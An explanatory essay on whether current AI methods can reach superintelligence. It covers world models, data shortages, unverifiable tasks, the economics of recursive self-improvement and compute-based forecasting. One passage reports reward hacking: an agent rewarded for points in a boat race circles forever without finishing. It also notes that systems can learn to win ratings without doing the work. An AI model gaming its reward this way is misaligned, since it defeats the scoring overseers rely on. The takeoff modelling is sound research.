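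Language models may learn some of this anyway. In 2022 researchers trained a small one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that its internal activity represented the board, and that it used this representation to choose moves. But in a later experiment, a transformer learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York even though its internal map was full of impossible routes. A model like that could fail when a road closes.

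Systems built specifically to model the world are also at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that an agent can walk around in, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's systems to GPT-2. If he is right, LeCun's approach would also need a great deal of scaling. The most useful training data would be first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

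Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots could not come close to matching an eight-year-old's abilities. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a critic who answered that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people.

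LeCun is right that this is not yet superintelligence, which must cover virtually every domain. His examples are weaker evidence about what current methods can achieve, because a system could outdo a whole research field at theory, software and experimental design while people handled the equipment. It would still need to predict physical results well enough to design good experiments, and performance in mathematics is little evidence of whether current models can do that. AAAI's chapter on physical agents argues that an agent must act in the world to learn how to act in it, but it found no intrinsic obstacle to building agents that match people.

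### Forming new concepts

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and more weights but always has some holes. He thinks a model with fixed weights can recombine stored ideas but cannot invent a truly new one, such as the idea of number, which people once invented. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a "symbolic" system, which handles explicit concepts and rules.

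Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of deep learning, has argued for such combinations for decades. He holds that neural networks perform well on problems close to their training data but unreliably on problems far from it, because they lack explicit variables and rules that apply to every case. In July 2025 he argued that the success of models that write and run code supported his view, since running code is a symbolic operation. Many AAAI respondents agreed at least in part, and 61.8% of those who answered thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

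Marcus's argument also applies to the Riemann proof, because Lean is a symbolic program. But if tools such as Lean are enough, he is objecting to neural networks working alone, which the labs no longer rely on. His argument would be an objection to the current paradigm only if models needed symbolic machinery built into them.

Cao's objection is harder to settle. A model with fixed weights can still define a new term in its notes and then reason with it. Astra did this on a small scale in the ARC games, where it expressed the rules of each game in its own shorthand, though this is a much smaller achievement than inventing negative numbers.

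The Riemann hypothesis was a good test because mathematicians had said beforehand that it would need new ideas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, told Patel in March 2026 that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. About five weeks before the proof, Tao suggested that it might come around 2050.

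Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains such an idea. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar techniques in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the full proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell whether the proof is a conceptual breakthrough or a skilful use of existing methods.

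A person also supplied part of the direction. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then went far ahead of him. Among other things, Claude suggested linking an enormous chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one kind of mathematical object to another. The chain grows longer as the range of numbers increases.

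If the proof contains a new concept, Cao's claim is wrong. If it contains only old ones, recombining existing ideas can achieve much more than Tao and many others believed, and fewer important problems need the ability that Cao says is missing. Either result would weaken the objection, though the second would leave open whether a model could have invented the zeta function in Riemann's hypothesis.

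### The shortage of human-written text

Pretraining uses text faster than people write it. The earlier formulas show roughly when this becomes a problem. Training compute is about 6ND, and the most efficient split uses about 20 tokens per weight, so N is D/20 and

C ≈ 0.3D²

The amount of data needed for training grows with the square root of compute. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at roughly 300 trillion tokens. A run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would go through all of that text once. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, training runs would reach that size in mid-2028.

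Developers can postpone the date by repeating text or adding images and video, but they bring it forward when they train small models on extra text, as they often do.

The obvious substitute for human writing is text written by models. Training on it carelessly makes a model worse, because the model learns earlier models' errors as facts and unusual material gradually disappears from the training data. A reliable filter prevents much of this. In mathematics, a model can write thousands of attempts, a checker can reject the wrong ones, and the developer can train on the rest. The Riemann proof alone probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI, so a shortage of human examples is unlikely to limit AI in mathematics.

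David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning until 2026 and studied under Sutton, wants to do without any human data. His AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised more than $1 billion to pursue superintelligence through experience and play.

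AlphaZero could learn chess only because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Running out of human text matters much less when a system can check its own work. On other tasks, the data in short supply is reliable scores of the system's work.

### Answers that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning can only improve what somebody can score. Programs and proofs are easy to score automatically. A business strategy is harder to score because its results may take years to appear and may depend partly on luck. It may also be impossible to tell which decision caused the results, since nobody can go back and try a different strategy.

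Developers can use substitutes for the missing score, such as ratings from people or from another model. A system under training may learn to get high ratings without doing the job well. OpenAI saw a simple version of this problem in its early years, when it rewarded an agent for collecting points in a boat race. The agent drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Sutton and Silver want agents to learn from the results of their actions in the world. This avoids the unreliable judge, but the results can take a long time to arrive. AlphaZero could play millions of games in the time a company takes to find out whether one product sells. A good simulator would speed up learning, which is one reason world models attract so much money. But few simulators of markets or institutions deserve much trust.

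### How far does success in mathematics carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people "can definitely test". *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this ability may not extend far beyond such tasks, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

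Claude produced both the Riemann proof and an explanation of it. A computer could check the proof, which was flawless, but no computer can check whether an explanation helps a mathematician understand. Claude's explanation ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge called it "slop" and decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but do not know what it is. This may be an unusually severe case, since so long an argument may have no short explanation. OpenAI's explanation of its October proof took 199 pages, and mathematicians could at least work through it.

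The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, considers the missing explanation the central problem. In his view, mathematics is about why something is true, and the proof does not explain that at all.

METR's software tests showed a similar divide between automatic scoring and human judgement.

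Even where scoring is automatic, progress has been uneven across tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor 65.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also worked much faster, but the gain in score is modest for a model that nearly completed FrontierMath. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee finds that Astra holds Epoch AI's record in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

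Some ability clearly carries over from proofs and programs, since the ARC games resemble neither. But those games have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike a wedding or a foreign policy. It would be good evidence of broader transfer if a model trained mainly on checkable tasks did expert work in other fields, and experienced judges preferred that work to leading specialists' in blind comparisons. No result so far comes close to showing this across the range that superintelligence requires.

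Much valuable work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a foreign policy. A trial can show whether a new drug helps patients, but it takes years, while a chip design can go through simulation in days. The cost and length of each test are what matter in such fields, and the gap narrows whenever somebody finds a cheaper test. AI research is unusually well placed, because researchers can often find out within hours, on a small model, whether a new training method lowers the loss. Yudkowsky's list of things that people can definitely test includes making AI better at making AI.

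## Could AI that does AI research make up the difference?

Effective compute grows 11-fold a year, and better algorithms contribute a factor of about three to that growth. If training runs stopped growing, algorithms alone would have to improve 11-fold a year to keep up the pace, so their efficiency would have to double 2.2 times as often as it does now. Human researchers probably could not achieve that, but AI might if it could take over the work of improving AI.

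In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call this process of machines designing better machines recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that Good's conclusion does not follow automatically, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may be limited by something other than intelligence.

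### When does the loop speed up?

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the loop. AI becomes able to do all AI research and finds better algorithms. These let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the larger team finds still better algorithms.

Economists describe research like this with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

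A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, the same research effort improves algorithms by a smaller percentage each year as the easy ideas run out.

In the long run, each doubling of research effort yields r doublings of efficiency, where

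r = λ / (1 − φ)

Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra effort produces more than one further doubling and progress speeds up, while if r is below 1, it produces less than one doubling and progress slows. The table shows how long each doubling would take if the first took a year and φ were 0.5.

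| λ | r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 57 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |

Growth in the bottom row is hyperbolic. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into a little over six years. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to run into limits long before that, bending the curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows where those limits are for AI research.

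Past growth rates give a rough estimate of r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the labs' staff and research compute have each roughly tripled every year. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, r would be 1, exactly on the boundary. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at frontier scale, to tenfold for everything developers do. With research effort tripling each year, r would be between 0.8 and 2.1.

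A software feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself may still speed up with help from other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds progress in other fields of research, which can feed back into AI, and economic growth, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when their strengths add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1, enough for explosive growth.

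In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, at which output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the result is better read as very fast growth that continues until something missing from the model limits it. The economic loops are slower than the software loop, since a lab can copy a better algorithm in an afternoon but a new chip factory takes years to build.

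### What if research needs experiments as well as ideas?

The historical estimate of r comes from a period when labs were adding both researchers and chips. In a loop driven by software alone, the number of automated researchers could grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed the same. Those researchers would still need compute to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

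F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the resulting research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better. If σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

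Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a lab gets 1,000 times as much labour with no extra compute. At σ = 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are both −1, so

F = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/1,000) ≈ 2

Research effort only doubles. The same calculation gives very different results at higher values of σ:

| Change in inputs | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same compute | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
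| 1,000 times the labour, same compute | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000 times the labour, 10 times the compute | 20 times | 100 times | 302 times |

At σ = 0.5, a lab with a thousand times the labour would gain almost nothing from more labour, but ten times the compute would raise its output tenfold. At σ = 2, the same increase in compute would raise output by only 14%.

In the same example, algorithms would have to improve at 2.2 times the present rate to replace growth in training compute. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, that would take about four times as much labour at σ = 2 and five times as much at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. These figures are too low if research compute also stops growing, because today's rate of progress depends partly on having more of it every year.

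Whether the loop can explode also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only according to its weight, which halves r in this example. In the fastest case in the earlier table, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress would fade. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1, meaning that progress makes further progress proportionally easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help.

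### Can labs replace compute with researchers?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more compute per employee a lab should buy as compute gets cheaper. The labs bought much more per employee, which gave an estimated σ of 2.58. By this measure, compute and researchers are good substitutes, and an explosion is at least possible.

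But raw computing power may be the wrong thing to count, because as models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In a second version, the researchers counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

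The same spending pattern led to these opposite answers because the price of compute can be measured in two ways. The labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute while the price of each calculation fell. Buyers who spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting cheaper are using it in place of something else. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and buyers who spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive probably cannot do without it.

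The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. They consist of 27 yearly observations, with some salaries pieced together from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

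Much depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Some results carry over very well, which is why scaling laws exist. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, so a small test would have understated its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that labs could directly measure how much compute and labour each speed up research by giving some teams more compute and others more labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

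### How much has AI already sped up AI research?

The most detailed figures from inside a lab are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Other measures also rose quickly:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 |
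| Speed-up of a small model's training code | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the human's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

All three results probably make AI look more useful for research than it is. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, although a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve even a fourfold speed-up on the same task. The comparison of research steps used only moments when a researcher had gone off course, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. Anthropic also tested moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

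In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure is somewhat lower. METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and its trial with early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

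Even if each researcher were four times as productive, the whole lab would not be four times as fast. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and left the other 20% unchanged, the work would take a fifth as long, and improving the automated part further would not help. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

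*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar limit into the loop. Better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because each kind of task depends on the others, a lab with millions of cheap AI researchers would still end up waiting for its human staff unless that share kept shrinking. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt to track the share of automated work. It divides a lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

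There is much less evidence that AI has sped up progress than that it has made researchers busier. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. It also reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. That rise shows that OpenAI's researchers find the models worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

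*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses Anthropic's survey to check whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points. If research effort quadrupled over the same period, it rose by about 9% per point, well below the required 15%.

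That result assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the reported gain would exceed. But if the true gain is only twofold, the effect is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at either rate of improvement. The effect per point has probably been rising, since a slightly better coding agent helps researchers far more than a slightly better GPT-2 would have.

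### Can agents decide what is worth investigating?

AI is best at research when it can easily check its own results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. They wrote tests for the software and kept fixing whatever failed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. Redwood, an AI safety research group, estimated in March 2026 that agents could succeed half the time on such tasks when they would take a person a month or more, and perhaps several years.

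They did much worse on a difficult AI research problem, improving something that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's worth of progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which to pursue. Redwood thinks little AI research is both cheap to check and possible without new ideas, since most experiments either cost a lot to run or require judgement.

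Researchers call this judgement "taste". An AI with better taste than the best human researchers would waste fewer experiments and so get more out of the same chips. Redwood thought in spring 2026 that this was at least several years away at the current rate of improvement. But it believes that much of today's progress comes from fairly routine research, so AIs that are fast engineers but have mediocre taste could still speed it up a great deal.

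Anthropic found that agents could do well on a more open problem when it came with a clear score. It asked them how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

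*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without an automatic score. The team asked agents to write papers answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the originals then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have seen the answers during training or found them online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

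One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for GPU experiments, and full access to the web.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without trouble, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU servers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the human authors had tried first, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach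 after five. The other tried a handful of detection methods, saw them fail, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's shorter account, says its members spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

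Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent worked with some real data but otherwise had similar problems. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one at scale.

The study has serious limits, most of them disclosed in the paper. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. A software fault wiped the Opus agents' working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Several members of the core team, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do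 frontier AI research.

The experiments also predate GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games reward exploring and giving up on wrong ideas, the skills the agents lacked, but they give much quicker feedback than a research project does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

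How much this weakness matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher could direct far more work. But two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's recipe, account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If that pattern holds, agents that are excellent at small improvements might soon run out of easy ones and have to wait for the next big idea.

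### Would automated AI research produce general superintelligence?

If AI does take over AI research and the loop speeds up, the resulting systems would be very good at improving AI but might not be good at much else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities contribute to the loop, so they could accelerate while the broad ones lagged.

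Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems doing AI research shut inside a data centre would produce models that score ever higher on tests but disappoint in the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

The argument starts from the claims that people need practice to get good at most things, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most kinds of work. Programming is an exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself. For most jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. No public archive shows every step of closing a funding round or negotiating with a militia.

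The usual answer is that better algorithms will learn from less data. Reed replies that even a vast improvement is no help if the relevant data do not exist. Reed thinks simulations would not solve this either, because AI researchers could not tell whether a simulation was realistic without access to the real activity. And some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, exists only once people make real choices. Superintelligence in most fields would therefore have to wait until companies had deployed AI throughout the economy. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

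*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests how narrow progress could become broad. While trying to raise its test scores, an AI doing AI research might discover a much better way of learning, one that lets a model update its own weights as it works. Such a model would not need to know how to negotiate before it was deployed if it could learn quickly on the job, much as a first-time founder can close a funding round without having practised on thousands of others. Anthropic likewise expects the skills needed for automated AI research to carry over to other sciences.

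Reed anticipates this too, and asks how AI researchers could judge a new learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. A lab can still measure how quickly a model learns by testing it on unfamiliar problems held out of training. ARC-AGI-3 already does this with small games. Success in these games may not carry over to negotiations or markets, but the test shows that researchers can measure fast learning without data from every job.

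Reed's isolated data centre is also unlike any frontier lab today. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell their models to businesses, so automated research and real-world use would advance at the same time. If customers agreed to share what happened when they used a model, that one model could learn from thousands of workplaces at once.

These replies weaken Reed's case that general ability must come long after automated AI research, but some delay seems likely wherever real-world results are slow to arrive. Anthropic expects more from the loop than Reed does, but it similarly argues that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

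## How do forecasters turn compute into dates, and how well have they done?

To turn compute into a date, forecasters estimate how much compute an advanced system would need and when someone will have that much. Supply is easier to estimate because spending, chips and algorithms have all followed fairly steady trends. But nobody has built such a system, so forecasters have to infer its requirements from the human brain, the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, or simulations of AI research.

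### Comparing training with the brain

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computation the brain does. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. A single H100 chip performs about that many operations per second on 16-bit numbers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites much higher figures for simulating the brain, from 10¹⁸ for its firing neurons to 10²⁵ for its chemistry, but simulating a brain in detail may take far more computation than matching what it does.

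Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate training compute. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the six comparisons and the weight that Cotra gave each:

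| Basis of the comparison | Median training compute (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
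| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are too low.

At the speed Carlsmith estimates, a brain would do only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, less than GPT-4's training took. Cotra's lifetime figure is far higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and partly because a low figure would have implied that existing systems already had a good chance of being transformative.

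The neural-network comparisons assume a model that does as much calculation per second of experience as a brain. Scaling laws give the number of examples it must learn from, and

training compute = calculation per second × seconds per example × number of examples

"Seconds per example" is the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called this the largest source of uncertainty.

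For supply, Cotra expected computing prices to halve every two and a half years and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives this forecast's median as about 2050.

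The forecast was weak on the supply side. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while forecasters using this method had expected 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year and the actual rate was about threefold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, assumed that progress on a transformative system would be even slower, and acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least attention.

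A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the most heavily weighted comparison requires 3 × 10³⁴:

years needed = ln(3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 10²³) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Growth of 3.6-fold a year gives 21 years, or 2041, and growth of 10.7-fold gives 11 years, or 2031. Faster growth also makes the date less sensitive to errors in the requirement. An error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by more than five years at 3.6-fold growth, but by only about three at 10.7-fold.

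Later versions of the forecast gave earlier dates than the original. By 2022, Cotra's own median was 2040. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson included AI's help with AI research and got 2043, and with Crox's corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030. The original forecast could still be right, because Cotra's definition required AI capable of raising world economic growth roughly tenfold, to 20–30% a year. AI could match people at most mental work well before that happened.

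The lifetime comparison, the smallest of the six, has already failed. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After five years in which algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times the lifetime figure, and Grok 4 was plainly not transformative. The other five comparisons still span nine orders of magnitude.

### Extending the trend in task length

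METR's time horizon allows a forecast that does not mention the brain. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. Models would reach that horizon in mid-2028 at METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, or in spring 2027 at the recent pace of three and a half months.

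The calculation assumes that the trend will continue and that somebody knows which horizon corresponds to which real ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine what happens to the trend if compute grows more slowly. They describe algorithmic progress with the standard research equation, but count only the compute used for experiments as research effort. If that compute and training compute grow at the same rate, then

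growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are continuous, or logarithmic. The constant ε measures how much the horizon lengthens when training compute rises and algorithms stay the same. As before, r is the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of research effort.

The researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated ε at 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. If r is 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, fourfold yearly growth in compute would double the horizon every 6.8 months, close to the trend METR first reported. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would take 13.6 months to double.

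They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. ε also seemed to fall as models got bigger, and allowing for this lengthened the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

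This result depends on compute being what limits research. Adding human staff to the equation changes the result little, but Whitfill and colleagues say the forecast holds only until AI can speed up its own development without more compute.

### Simulating the research process

The AI Futures Project tries to model that feedback directly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over programming and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In December 2025 the group replaced the models behind it with a new one, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. The main milestones are:

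| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI can replace a leading lab's entire programming staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can replace all the lab's human researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI exceeds the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

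The last definition compares AI with individuals, so it is less demanding than a comparison with tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

The simulation advances through time in a loop. A lab's compute, staff and AI models determine how much research it does. Research improves its algorithms, and better algorithms combined with more training compute raise effective compute. Higher effective compute makes the next models better at programming and improves their research taste. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

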